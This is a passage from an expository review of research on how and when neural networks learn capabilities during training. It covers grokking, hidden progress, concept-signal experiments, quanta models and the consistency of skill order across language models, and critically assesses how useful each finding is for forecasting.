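Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by deleting parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the answers markedly worse, while removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. The chess studies lacked this kind of evidence, which shows that the network uses the structure the researchers found.

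### Three phases

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they defined two measures to look for it earlier in training. The restricted loss is computed from only the part of the output that came from the five key frequencies, and shows how well the network would do with the rotation algorithm alone. The excluded loss is computed on the training examples with those frequencies removed, and shows how much the network could still get right by memorisation.

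| Phase | Steps | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | low and flat | high and flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular calculation. In the middle phase, the network still gets the training examples right but comes to rely on the rotation circuit to do so, which is why the excluded loss rises. It still does poorly on unseen sums because what it memorised also affects the output and outweighs the circuit's contribution.

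The researchers attribute the last phase to weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Both solutions fit the training examples, but the rotation circuit does so with smaller parameters, so weight decay gradually removes the memorised solution. Test accuracy jumps during this removal, after the circuit has formed.

Someone tracking these measures could therefore have seen the circuit form over 8,000 steps while the test loss hardly changed. Here the internal change came before the improvement in performance, unlike in Hex, where search helped the agent.

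### What a forecaster would need to know

The three phases occurred in the same order in four more runs with different seeds. All the networks had finished memorising by about step 1,400, but the timing of circuit formation and cleanup varied between networks. The networks also used different frequencies. One used 40, 44 and 53, and another used 17, 32, 42 and 51.

Both measures are awkward for forecasting because they require the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues read off the finished networks. They mention that the excluded loss can instead be computed separately for each of the 56 possible frequencies and the largest value taken, which gives much the same curves. A forecaster could use this method during a run, but only if somebody had already worked out the algorithm from an earlier network, which is impossible for a capability that no network has yet had.

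A falling restricted loss is a good reason to expect generalisation, but Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict when the jump will happen. They know of no value of the restricted loss at which cleanup must begin. The order also has only three stages, so there is little to predict beyond the jump itself.

Even these stages depend on the training setup. When Nanda and colleagues trained on 60% or more of the pairs, the network generalised immediately. With 10% or 20%, it had not generalised after 40,000 steps. Their networks also failed to generalise without weight decay or some substitute for it, although Power and colleagues' million-step example used no weight decay.

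Other researchers have removed the delay or produced it deliberately. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Grok for You*, first trained a smaller, weaker network and copied its representations of the input symbols into a larger one, which generalised without delay. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced grokking on images, language and molecules and eliminated it on arithmetic. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) said that earlier work had not explained the length of the delay.

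### Hidden progress with nothing to memorise

A long plateau does not require memorisation. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on random strings of n bits to report whether k particular bits contained an odd or even number of ones, without indicating which bits mattered. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of three. Finding only some of the right bits does not improve accuracy, because a network that relies on two right bits and one wrong one does no better than chance.

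The networks trained on new examples at every step, so they could not succeed by memorising them. Even so, most showed no improvement for a long time, and then their error fell rapidly.

In a million trials, Barak and colleagues saw no success near the start. A blind search for the right bits would sometimes succeed early by luck, which suggests that training is not a blind search, though it looks like one. When they trained repeatedly from the same initial parameters with different random examples, the networks succeeded at similar times, so the timing depended mostly on the initial parameters. If the same holds for the networks described earlier that learned sixteen output digits in a different order with each seed, that order may have been largely settled before training began.

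Barak and colleagues trace the progress to a small difference in the corrections that training makes. From the beginning, the average correction to the parameters for the relevant bits differs slightly in size from the correction for the others, and training amplifies the difference. They followed

ρ(t) = the largest absolute change in any parameter between the start and step t,

and found that it grew steadily while the error stayed near 50%. For a simplified network with k of at least 3, they also proved that as n increases, the share of the time to a perfect solution spent at 49% error or worse approaches 100%. The plateau is thus what steady progress looks like when we measure it by error rate.

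Unlike the restricted loss, ρ can be computed without knowing the solution. It also grew differently when the networks trained on meaningless labels, so its growth reflects more than parameters changing. But to predict when the error will fall, a forecaster would need to know how large ρ must become first.

### Predicting whether a network will generalise

In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023), Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues looked in the training loss alone for an early sign that a network would generalise. They wanted to avoid training for thousands of steps on runs that never would. In one of their runs, on addition modulo 97, the network memorised the training examples before step 300 and generalised at about step 7,000. Another run, with different settings, still had not generalised at step 10,000.

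They noticed that the training loss of successful runs tended to oscillate. To measure this, they took the loss over the first 400 steps, filtered out its slow downward trend, and computed the energy of the remainder, essentially the sum of its squares. They did this for many combinations of learning rate (the size of each correction) and weight decay, then compared the results with accuracy on unseen sums at step 10,000. The patterns of energy and accuracy across these combinations looked similar. If the relationship is reliable, the first 400 steps could be used to predict a jump in accuracy at step 7,000.

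The evidence for that is weak. We cannot infer from a resemblance between two maps how often the method would miss a success or raise a false alarm. Notsawo and colleagues also found that large learning rates can increase the oscillations without producing generalisation. And because they compared different settings, the oscillations might partly reflect the learning rate and weight decay, which the developer already knows. Telling apart runs that differ only in seed would be a harder test. The method also predicts only whether a run will grok, not when, as Howe (2026) notes in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, which scores warning signals on 466 grokking runs.

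### Delayed generalisation in language models

Language models usually see most of their training text only once, so it is not obvious that they can grok. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) examined ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, an open 7-billion-parameter model. They counted a training passage as memorised once the model's loss on it was low and stayed close to its final value. They then matched groups of passages with similar benchmark questions in mathematics, code, common sense and organic chemistry.

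The researchers found no single moment when the model switched from memorising to generalising. But in the matched groups they plotted, accuracy on the questions rose only after the loss on the passages had levelled off. The delay was longer for groups the model memorised later, which they took to be harder.

OLMoE is built from many small subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each word. After the loss levelled off, different passages began to take more similar routes through the experts, and each passage's route became smoother from layer to layer. These two measures correlated with benchmark accuracy at 0.92 to 0.99 in absolute value, far more consistently than training loss did. But with at most ten checkpoints, any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly. Li and colleagues also used only checkpoints after accuracy had begun its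 sustained rise, so the correlations do not show that the measures could have predicted when that rise would start.

Another weakness of the design is that Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, so the original training may not account for the whole pattern. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) point this out in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*. They instead trained their own models, with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters, for 2,000 steps on web text and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps.

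Their test used pairs of sentences such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. The researchers searched the training text for the phrase that determines whether each sentence is correct (here "this sketch" or "this sketches"). If either version appeared word for word, the pair counted as exposed, and otherwise as unexposed. The lag is the number of steps between the first checkpoint with 80% accuracy on exposed pairs and the first with 80% on unexposed pairs.

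| Grammatical pattern (60-million-parameter model) | Lag in run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun, first set ("this sketch") | 500 | 200 | 100 |
| Determiner and noun, second set | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subject and verb, first set ("Paula references") | 500 | 300 | 400 |
| Subject and verb, second set ("the students perform") | 300 | 900 | unexposed pairs never reached 80% |
| Irregular past forms ("the mushroom went bad") | 500 | 600 | 500 |
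| Sentences beginning "there is" | 500 | 400 | 400 |

Muckatira and colleagues tested whether group size alone could explain these lags by dividing the same pairs at random 1,000 times. Every positive lag in the table except the 100-step one was larger than random divisions would usually produce (p < 0.05).

This is reasonable evidence of a delay, but not necessarily of memorisation followed by generalisation. Phrases that occur word for word in web text tend to contain common words, and a model may handle common words better without having memorised anything. Random division doesn't rule this out, because both groups contain common and rare words. A pair also counted as exposed if its phrase appeared anywhere in the 2,000 steps, even if only after the model had reached 80%. The six sets were selected from 67. The researchers excluded 19 that the model learned too early and 27 on which it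 never reached 80%, among others, so we can't tell from the table how common such delays are.

The order of learning can also change with the accuracy threshold. In one run, accuracy on unexposed pairs passed 70% at step 500 for the first determiner set and at step 600 for the first subject-verb set. The subject-verb set also passed 80% at step 600, but the determiner set did not reach that threshold until step 1,000. Unexpectedly, the 35-million-parameter model reached 80% on most unexposed sets before the 130-million-parameter model, though the larger model also trained with a lower learning rate.

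Muckatira and colleagues also examined the models' attention heads, the components that compute attention patterns. By the time accuracy on unexposed pairs reached 80%, a few heads had begun to link the word being tested to the earlier word that determines its form, such as "sketch" to "this". But they compared individual heads only at step 100 and at the step where accuracy reached 80%, so their results cannot show whether the links formed early enough to serve as a warning. Training loss fell smoothly throughout and could not be used to predict when each pattern would arrive.

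## Object categories and simple images: what decides which concept comes first

The studies of chess and arithmetic recorded when concepts appeared, but seldom showed why one came before another. AlphaZero may have learned material first because it matters in every game, has a large effect on the result, or is easy to compute, or because other concepts depend on it. Researchers have tried to separate such causes by studying networks simple enough that they can calculate the order of learning, and by using artificial data in which they can change one cause at a time.

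### An order that follows from a formula

A linear network only multiplies its inputs by parameters and adds up the results, layer after layer. Adding a second layer doesn't let the network compute anything new, but it changes how the network learns. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out how this learning proceeds in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

They split the training data into independent patterns, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition. Each pattern links a combination of inputs to a combination of outputs. It has a strength s, which is larger when the link is stronger or holds across more of the data. To reproduce the pattern, the network needs a parameter w₁ in the first layer and w₂ in the second whose product, a, equals s. Training changes them at the rates

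τ dw₁/dt = w₂(s − a) and τ dw₂/dt = w₁(s − a),

where τ is a constant that is larger when each training correction is smaller. The bracket is the error that remains. Each parameter's rate of change is multiplied by the other parameter, so learning is slow while both are small, speeds up as they grow, and levels off as the error disappears. If the two parameters start out equal and their product starts at a small value a₀, the time to reach half strength is

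t = (τ/2s) ln((s − a₀)/a₀).

With a₀ = 0.001, a pattern of strength 3 takes about 1.33τ to reach half its final strength, and a pattern of strength 1 takes 3.45τ. When the stronger pattern reaches its halfway point, the weaker one is at only 1.4% of its final strength.

This result depends on the second layer. In a network with only one layer of parameters, every pattern reaches half strength after about 0.69τ, however strong it is, so the order depends on the network's depth as well as the data.

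The order also depends on the starting values, but only logarithmically. If the weaker pattern started at 0.01, ten times higher than the other, it would still come second, at 2.30τ. To come first, at 1.10τ, it would have to start at 0.1, about a hundred times higher than the other. Different seeds should therefore give the same order if the strengths are well separated and the starting values are small and similar.

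The formula also assumes small training corrections and uncorrelated inputs. In one simulation, a nonlinear network followed much the same curves, but Saxe and colleagues warn that this similarity is "likely to be problem dependent". *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) derives the same inverse relation between strength and learning time for a simplified model of next-word prediction.

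### Animals and plants before canaries and salmon

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) applies the theory to categories of objects. One of its examples uses a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Suppose a network must learn three properties of each. All four grow. The animals move and the plants have roots. Each has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. The decomposition then gives four patterns, and the formula gives the time the network takes to learn each one, again with a₀ = 0.001.

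| Pattern | Strength | Time to half strength |
|---|---|---|
| What all four have in common | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 1.49τ |
| Animal or plant | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 2.15τ |
| Canary or salmon | 1 | 3.45τ |
| Oak or rose | 1 | 3.45τ |

The distinction between animals and plants is stronger because it helps predict the properties of all four items, whereas the distinction between canary and salmon helps with only two. Saxe and colleagues generated larger datasets by letting properties mutate along the branches of an evolutionary tree. Broader distinctions were again stronger, so the network learned them first.

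Children, too, generally learn broad distinctions before finer ones, a pattern developmental psychologists call progressive differentiation. Their understanding can reorganise abruptly after a long stable period, and they sometimes believe false things nobody taught them, such as that worms have bones. The network makes similar mistakes. Once it can tell animals from plants, but not yet a canary from a salmon, it attributes flight to both. In the example above, its estimate that a salmon can fly rises from near 0 to about 0.38 before falling back. A network with one layer never goes through such a phase.

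The resemblance is qualitative, since Saxe and colleagues did not fit their curves to the ages at which children learn particular categories. People also don't always learn broad categories before fine ones. They learn middle-level names, such as "bird", more quickly than "animal" or "robin". Saxe and colleagues point out that naming studies usually involve older children, while the evidence for broad distinctions coming first includes studies of infants who cannot yet speak. But even in experiments that use artificial categories and tightly control frequency, people often learn the middle level first.

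With different data, the theory can also produce this order. Suppose canaries and salmon were opposites on three more properties, with one scored +1, the other −1 and the plants 0. The strength of the canary–salmon distinction would rise to √7, and the network would learn it at 1.49τ, before it could tell animals from plants. Saxe and colleagues describe similar structures that favour the middle or lowest level of a hierarchy.

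The theory predicts that a network learns the strongest distinction first, even if it isn't the broadest. We should expect a network to learn concepts in the same order as a child only if its training data and the child's experience have a similar structure. Researchers who don't measure the structure of the data before looking at the order could explain either order after the fact.

### Simple solutions first

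Networks often learn a rough, simple solution before a complicated one, which researchers call simplicity bias. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) defines a simple solution as one that needs few units. A unit may be a neuron, an image filter or an attention head, depending on the type of network.

A wide network can behave like a narrower one, for example when some of its units have parameters of zero. The narrow network's best solution is then usually a saddle point for the wide one, a point where the training updates vanish even though better solutions exist. Training slows near this point, so the error plateaus. Eventually another unit begins to contribute, and the error falls until the network approaches the next saddle.

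Units can join one or a few at a time for two reasons. In linear networks, it happens because patterns in the data differ in strength, as described above. In linear self-attention, a simplified version of a transformer's attention layer, it happens because the units start with different random parameters. Their growth roughly follows the equation dv/dt = v², which turns a small lead into a large one. If two units start at 0.010 and 0.009, the second is still at about 0.08 when the first reaches 1.

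Zhang and colleagues tested this account on data with three patterns. When they made the patterns equally strong, the linear network kept only its first plateau, but the attention network still had plateaus, though shorter ones. Adding attention heads also shortened the plateaus, because the largest starting values lie closer together when there are more heads. Widening the linear network had little effect. Similar-looking stages can therefore depend mainly on the data in one network and on the random seed in another.

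The calculations cover two-layer networks, and Zhang and colleagues offer only a conjecture about deeper ones. They also expect the stages to disappear when the starting parameters are large. A solution that needs few units may not seem simple to a person, so simplicity bias alone gives little reason to expect networks to learn concepts in the order people do.

### Colour, size and concept signal

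Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, changed the data directly. They trained diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture over many small steps, to draw a circle of a requested colour and size. The training images showed large red, large blue and small red circles in equal numbers, but no small blue ones. To draw a small blue circle, a model had to vary colour and size separately. The researchers measured how many training steps a model needed to get each concept right in this new combination 80% of the time.

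They define the concept signal of a concept z as

σ = |∂G/∂z|,

where G is the process that turns a description into an image. It measures how much the image changes when only that concept changes. For a strong colour signal, the researchers used a red of (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and a blue of (0.1, 0.1, 0.9), where the three numbers are the amounts of red, green and blue light. For a weak one, they used (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), which are a quarter as far apart. They varied the size signal by changing the difference between large and small circles.

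The models learned a concept faster when its signal was stronger, and the researchers could reverse the order of learning by changing the strength of the signals. When asked for a small blue circle, a model first drew a small red one if size had the stronger signal, and a large blue one if colour did. Frequency can't explain the reversal because the numbers of images stayed the same.

The image descriptions also matter. In another experiment, with shapes instead of sizes, Park and colleagues deleted the word "red" from some descriptions of red triangles. The more often they did this, the longer the models took to learn to draw a blue triangle, which was missing from the training images. When they deleted the word every time, the models drew red triangles even when asked for blue ones.

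*Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024) reproduces the effect of concept signal in models simple enough to solve mathematically. It also predicts, and confirms in diffusion models, that the error on new combinations of concepts can fall, rise and fall again early in training. A model's performance on a concept could therefore pass a threshold and then drop back below it.

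### Abilities that ordinary prompts miss

The small blue circles also showed that a model may not do something it can do when asked in the normal way. Park and colleagues compared five runs and found that, with ordinary prompts, some drew the circle correctly almost every time after about 8,000 steps, while others never learned to.

The researchers then tried two other methods on the same checkpoints. In one, they requested a more intense blue than the training data contained. In the other, they altered the model's internal representation of the request, strengthening the part for "blue" and weakening the part for "large". Both methods worked in all five runs from about step 6,000. Park and colleagues call this kind of ability a hidden capability.

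Neither method worked earlier in training, and both began to work at about the same step whatever the seed, which suggests that their success depends on what the model has learned and not just on the exaggerated request. Park and colleagues conclude that the models first learned to control colour and size separately, and only later learned to connect ordinary requests to that ability. As a check, they took the component that processes requests from the final checkpoint and inserted it into earlier ones. Ordinary requests then worked from about the same step as the special methods for some seeds but not for others, so the evidence for this explanation is mixed. The early step reported for the special methods is also somewhat generous, because the researchers tried five intensities of colour and counted the best result.

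The gap can be much larger. Park and colleagues trained a model on photographs of celebrities that included no women in hats. Ordinary prompts failed to produce a woman in a hat even after two million training steps, but altering the model's internal representation began to work at around 500,000 steps.

The measured time at which an ability emerges therefore depends on how hard testers try to elicit it. In the small-circle experiment, the special methods would have given about 2,000 steps' notice that ordinary prompts would start working, in the runs where they eventually did. But those methods would not have predicted the hidden ability itself, which, unlike the rotation circuit in modular arithmetic, seemed to appear suddenly even inside the network.

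### Skills in order of frequency

Another account gives the leading role to how often a skill is useful. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that what networks learn comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a small algorithm, and a network either has it or does not. Networks should learn the most useful quanta first. If the k-th most common quantum helps with a share of examples

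pₖ ∝ k^−(α+1),

and the number of steps needed to learn it is proportional to 1/pₖ, then average loss falls smoothly even though each quantum arrives suddenly.

Michaud and colleagues tested this on 500 artificial tasks. Each was an odd-or-even task like those of Barak and colleagues, with three relevant bits in a 100-bit string. With α = 0.4, the first task appeared about 25 times as often as the tenth. The networks learned the tasks roughly in order of frequency and learned each one abruptly, while the average error fell smoothly. The tasks were equally complex and none was built from another, so frequency was the only systematic difference between them.

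In real text, Michaud and colleagues found that language models' predictions of most tokens improved at several model sizes rather than one, which suggests that each of these predictions draws on several quanta. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) proposes that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel.

A model that predicts the right order may still get the timing wrong. Under the quanta model, the tenth skill takes about 25 times as long to learn as the first when α = 0.4. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares this with a "domino" model, which implies that the number of skills grows in proportion to training time, so the tenth would take only ten times as long. The paper finds that the domino model is somewhat closer to published results on how loss falls, but does not claim that the model fully describes them.

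### Telling the causes apart

In the linear theory, the strength s of a pattern depends on both frequency and signal, meaning how many examples contain the pattern and how large its effect is in each. Complexity and dependence are also hard to tell apart, because a complex skill often contains simpler ones. Separating the causes requires experiments that change one and hold the others fixed.

| Possible cause | Change to make | Expected effect |
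|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Include more examples that need the skill | The network learns it earlier |
| Strength of signal | Make the concept alter the image or answer more, with the same number of examples | The network learns it earlier |
| Complexity | Lengthen the calculation, with no simpler skill to build on | The network learns it later |
| Dependence | Remove the examples that teach the earlier skill | The network learns the later skill much more slowly, or never |

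In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) made the last of these changes. They note that the original quanta model treated skills as independent. In their new data, each of four basic tasks depended on its own set of four bits, and a composite task depended on all sixteen. Networks trained on equal numbers of examples of all five tasks learned the basic ones first. Complexity alone could explain that order, but if it did, removing the basic tasks would not make the composite one harder to learn.

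When training included the basic tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task, typically within 200 million examples. Without the basic tasks, none of 40 networks learned it, even after two billion examples of the composite task itself. A shortage of composite examples can't explain these failures, since the networks saw far more of them than the successful networks had needed.

The networks probably worked out the four basic answers in an early layer and combined them in a later one. This would explain why networks with two hidden layers learned the composite task faster than networks with one. But the explanation is incomplete, because the basic tasks also helped networks with one hidden layer, which had no later hidden layer in which to combine the answers. Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and do not know how common such strong dependence is in real data.

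Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, combine several of the causes in one rule. The time to learn a skill q is

T ∝ κ/p,

where p is the share of examples that require q and κ is its conditional complexity, meaning how hard it is to learn given what the network already has. For example, calculating x⁸ is hard from scratch but much easier for a network that can already square numbers. On 64 tasks of equal complexity, the rank correlation between a task's frequency and when the network learned it was −0.80. More frequent tasks generally came earlier, but there were many exceptions.

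The researchers then built pairs of tasks in which the "child" was defined in terms of the "parent". The child's answer was 0 if the parent's answer and the result of a further calculation were both 1, and 1 otherwise. The networks learned the parents first when child questions were 1.1 times as frequent as parent questions, but learned most of the children first when child questions were five times as frequent. The networks could find a direct way to get the child's answer without using the parent's, so a skill that looks like a prerequisite from a task's definition may not be one for a network.

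Under this rule, the order depends on both frequency and difficulty, so a rare skill can come early if it is easy, and a difficult one can if it is common enough. But κ is hard to know in advance, and anyone who infers it from the observed order can make the rule fit any order.

### What changes when the data change

In principle, knowing why a network learns concepts in a certain order makes that order easier to forecast. For a deep linear network, researchers can compute the order from the data before training begins. This is rarely possible with real data. Park and colleagues could not calculate the concept signal for their celebrity photographs because nobody knows the process that generated them. For larger models, forecasters mostly have to rely on the order seen in earlier runs.

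That order may change if the data changes. A developer who has watched many runs of the parent and child tasks at the 1.1 ratio might treat learning of the parent task as a warning that the model will learn the child task next. If the next dataset contains five times as many child questions as parent questions, the model will usually learn the child task without that warning. Repeating the original training runs with more seeds would not have revealed the problem, because every run would have used the same mixture of data. Adding code or scientific papers to a language model's training text likewise changes the frequency of many skills at once.

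The order should be harder to change when learning one concept depends on learning another. In the experiment with the composite task, changing how often tasks appear would not help much if the network could not learn the composite task without the basic ones. Before relying on such an order, a forecaster would want evidence that researchers had tried and failed to reverse it by changing the data.

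## Ninety-one skills in language models of different sizes and makers

If language models that differ in size, maker and training text all learned the same skills in the same order, that order would be a reasonable guide to how the next model will learn them. Researchers can test this on models that have already finished training.

Early studies looked at broad types of knowledge. In 2021, Leo Liu and colleagues probed checkpoints of RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in words missing from a text. According to Chang, Tu and Bergen's summary in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, that study and a similar one found that such models learned rules of syntax early, and world knowledge and reasoning later and less stably.

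In 2026, a different group, led by Emmy Liu, tested much narrower skills. They proposed that during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, skills emerge in a stable order that is consistent across models, with simple skills coming before the skills built from them. They called this the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis. They also predicted that tasks a model represents in similar ways would have similar learning curves.

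### From copying to multi-step arithmetic

The researchers wrote 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. In the simple tasks, a model might have to copy the string "gTpigTHK", turn "child" into "children", name the capital of Afghanistan, or subtract 3 from 10 and multiply the result by 4. Most composite tasks chain simple ones together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", or translating "hola" into English and spelling the result backwards ("olleh"). Only an exactly correct answer counts.

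The tests covered four families of openly published models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters: OLMo-2, OLMo-3, Pythia and LLM360. The LLM360 family includes two 7-billion-parameter models, Amber (trained mostly on natural language) and Crystal (trained with an emphasis on code). The paper lists nine models in its text but ten in its main table, including a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The 45 pairs in the headline result require ten models, since nine would give only 36.

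Copying and working out whom a pronoun refers to in an easy sentence came first in every family. Simple operations on letters followed, such as changing "b" to "B", and then changes of word form, such as "run" to "running". Tasks that need knowledge of the world or of another language came later. Multi-step arithmetic, harder reasoning and many of the composites came last or not at all.

Liu and colleagues used about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens of training, or one every 50 billion tokens on average. The Pythia runs ended at 300 billion tokens. With 91 tasks and so few checkpoints, many tasks must share an emergence time.

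Some tests are also very short. Three logic tests have 12 true-or-false questions each, and a model that guesses has about a 2% chance of getting at least 10 right, enough to pass an 80% threshold. If it guessed afresh at each of 20 checkpoints, it would have about a one-in-three chance of passing at least once. Real checkpoints resemble their neighbours, so the actual risk is probably lower. In an appendix, the researchers required a model to stay above 80% for three checkpoints in a row. The average correlation was still 0.79, so lucky passes don't explain the main result.

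### How much agreement is 0.81?

With an 80% threshold, the rank correlations between pairs of models average 0.81 and range from 0.64 to 0.93. Similar size seems to matter more than a shared maker. OLMo-2 1B agrees more closely with Pythia 1.4B (0.92), which had different training data, than with OLMo-2 13B (0.72). The lowest correlation is between OLMo-2 13B and Pythia 410M. Agreement is weakest between large and small models, which is a problem for developers because they usually want to forecast a large new model from smaller old ones.

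Even a correlation of 0.81 does not require two models to agree in much detail. Suppose they agree only on which half of the skills is easy and which is hard, and learn the skills within each half in random order. On a scale from 0 to 1, evenly spread ranks have a variance of 1/12. The average ranks of the two halves are 1/4 and 3/4, and the variance of those two averages is 1/16. Only this part of the variation is common to both models, so the expected correlation is

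ρ ≈ (1/16) / (1/12) = 0.75.

For k equal groups, the same calculation gives 1 − 1/k², so three groups are enough for 0.89.

Liu and colleagues put all the skills that a model never learns in a tie for last place, which can raise the figure further. If neither model learns a share u of the skills, and the two learn the others in unrelated orders, the expected correlation is

ρ ≈ 3u / (3u + (1 − u)²).

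| What the two models have in common | Expected rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Neither learns the same third of the skills; the rest are in random order | 0.69 |
| An easy half and a hard half, with random order inside each | 0.75 |
| Neither learns the same half of the skills; the rest are in random order | 0.86 |
| Easy, middling and hard thirds, with random order inside each | 0.89 |

The observed average of 0.81 falls in the middle of this range. The paper does not report how many skills each model failed to learn, so we can't tell how much of the agreement comes from ties. Ties may also explain why models of similar size agree best, since these models probably fail at similar tasks. The p-values, all below 10⁻⁷, show only that the orders are related, which would also be true if the models shared nothing more than a split into easy and hard skills.

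Still, the closest pairs probably agree on more than how to split the skills into two groups. A correlation of 0.93 corresponds to nearly four equal groups in a fixed order, if ties do not affect it. The most direct check would be to recalculate each correlation using only the skills both models learned, but Liu and colleagues do not report this.

### When each model is its own yardstick

The paper's appendix repeats the comparison for nine models under four definitions of emergence, two with absolute thresholds and two with relative ones.

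| Definition of emergence | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.860 | 0.597 | 0.955 |
| 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | 0.790 | 0.599 | 0.961 |
| 50% of the model's best score | 0.528 | 0.085 | 0.866 |
| 80% of the model's best score | 0.500 | 0.077 | 0.773 |

Pythia 1.4B and OLMo-2 13B have the lowest correlation under both relative thresholds, and in both cases it is not statistically distinguishable from zero. With a fixed 50% threshold, their correlation is 0.72.

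Liu and colleagues suggest that relative thresholds give misleading dates because a weak model can pass one almost at random while still scoring close to zero. They argue that a fixed threshold better marks when the underlying computation starts to work, and that this happens in the same order across models.

That is a good reason to prefer absolute thresholds, but it doesn't show that the higher correlations reflect a detailed order. A relative threshold also breaks up the large tie at the end, because it gives an emergence time to any skill on which the model ever scored above zero. The drop from 0.86 to 0.53 could therefore come from noise in the relative dates, from the loss of the ties, or both. Agreement on the order of the skills that models do learn probably lies between the two figures.

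### Components and composites

The researchers built the composites, so they know which simple skills each one contains. For example, turning "run" into "RUNNING" requires changing the form of the word and putting it in capitals. The hypothesis predicts that no composite will emerge before either of its components.

| Result | Cases (of 76) | Share | Share expected from random order |
|---|---|---|---|
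| Composite no earlier than its components | 54 | 71% | 33% |
| Composite before one component (weak inversion) | 19 | 25% | 33% |
| Composite before both components (strong inversion) | 3 | 4% | 33% |

The last column assumes two components and no ties. The observed pattern is far from random, but the prediction that components always come first fails in more than a quarter of the cases. The paper doesn't explain how 38 composites and nine or ten models yield 76 cases.

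The count of successes is somewhat generous because it includes composites that emerge at the same checkpoint as their components and composites that never emerge. Several composites that required spelling a word backwards stayed close to zero throughout training, so they could hardly have violated the prediction.

All three strong inversions involve the task of giving a first letter. The simple version shows the model a whole sentence ("the cat went up the tree") and expects "t", while the composites show it a single word, such as "afghanistan", and expect "A". So the simple task may be harder than the first-letter step in the composites. A model can also learn to answer "A" directly, without first learning to capitalise whole words.

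The 54 successes do not show that the components were prerequisites either. A composite gives the model more ways to go wrong, so it would tend to pass 80% later than its components even if the model didn't need to learn them first. It would be difficult to test this by removing the text that teaches a component, as Michaud and colleagues did with their artificial tasks, because web text is full of plurals and capital letters.

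### Predicting a learning curve from activations

Liu and colleagues also tried to predict the whole learning curve of a composite task from how the model represents it. They used function vectors, which are lists of numbers that summarise a model's activations while it performs a task. The method has four steps:

1. For each task, they gave the model prompts that showed how to do it and kept only the prompts that the model answered correctly. They recorded the activations at the last position before the answer and averaged them. For most models they used all the activations at one layer, and for OLMo-2 13B the outputs of selected attention heads.
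2. They measured how similar each pair of vectors was with K(vᵢ, vⱼ) = exp(−‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖² / 2σ²). This is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the constant σ.
3. They held out one composite task. For each point in training, they took the accuracies y of all the other tasks and calculated weights α = (K + λI)⁻¹y, where K is the table of similarities among those tasks, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that limits overfitting.
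4. They multiplied each weight by the held-out task's similarity to the corresponding known task and added up the results. This gave the predicted accuracy at that point, and doing it for every point gave a curve.

As a simplified example, suppose there are only two known tasks, with almost no similarity to each other, and the model scores 90% on one and 30% on the other. If the held-out task has a similarity of 0.8 to the first and 0.2 to the second, the prediction is close to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%.

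The researchers did this for 26 composites, after dropping those whose scores hardly changed. The average R² ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 across models. In OLMo-2 7B, the prediction for translating French into English capitals had an R² of 0.99 and an average error of 1.7 percentage points, but for translating English into French capitals, R² was only 0.51.

R² here is the square of the correlation between the predicted and actual curves, so it measures their shape but not their height. A predicted curve that rose to 40% would score a perfect 1 even if the actual curve rose in the same way to 80%. The average errors are more informative, and ranged from 7 to 20 percentage points when the known tasks included other composites. When the known tasks were all simple, the errors were 13.5 points higher on average, although R² often changed little and increased for two models. The simple tasks helped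 to predict the shape of a composite's curve, but gave a poor estimate of how well the model would do.

Most of the curves also rise during training, and any two rising curves are correlated. The paper does not compare the predictions with a simple baseline, such as the average curve of the other composites, so it does not show how much the function vectors contribute.

This method fills in a missing curve, but it does not forecast. It predicts a model's accuracy on a held-out task at 500 billion tokens from its accuracy on other tasks at 500 billion tokens. It also uses a function vector for the held-out task, which comes from prompts that the model has already answered correctly. Liu and colleagues do not state which checkpoint supplied the vectors, but it must have been able to solve some of the prompts, and if it came from the end of training, it had already learned the task.

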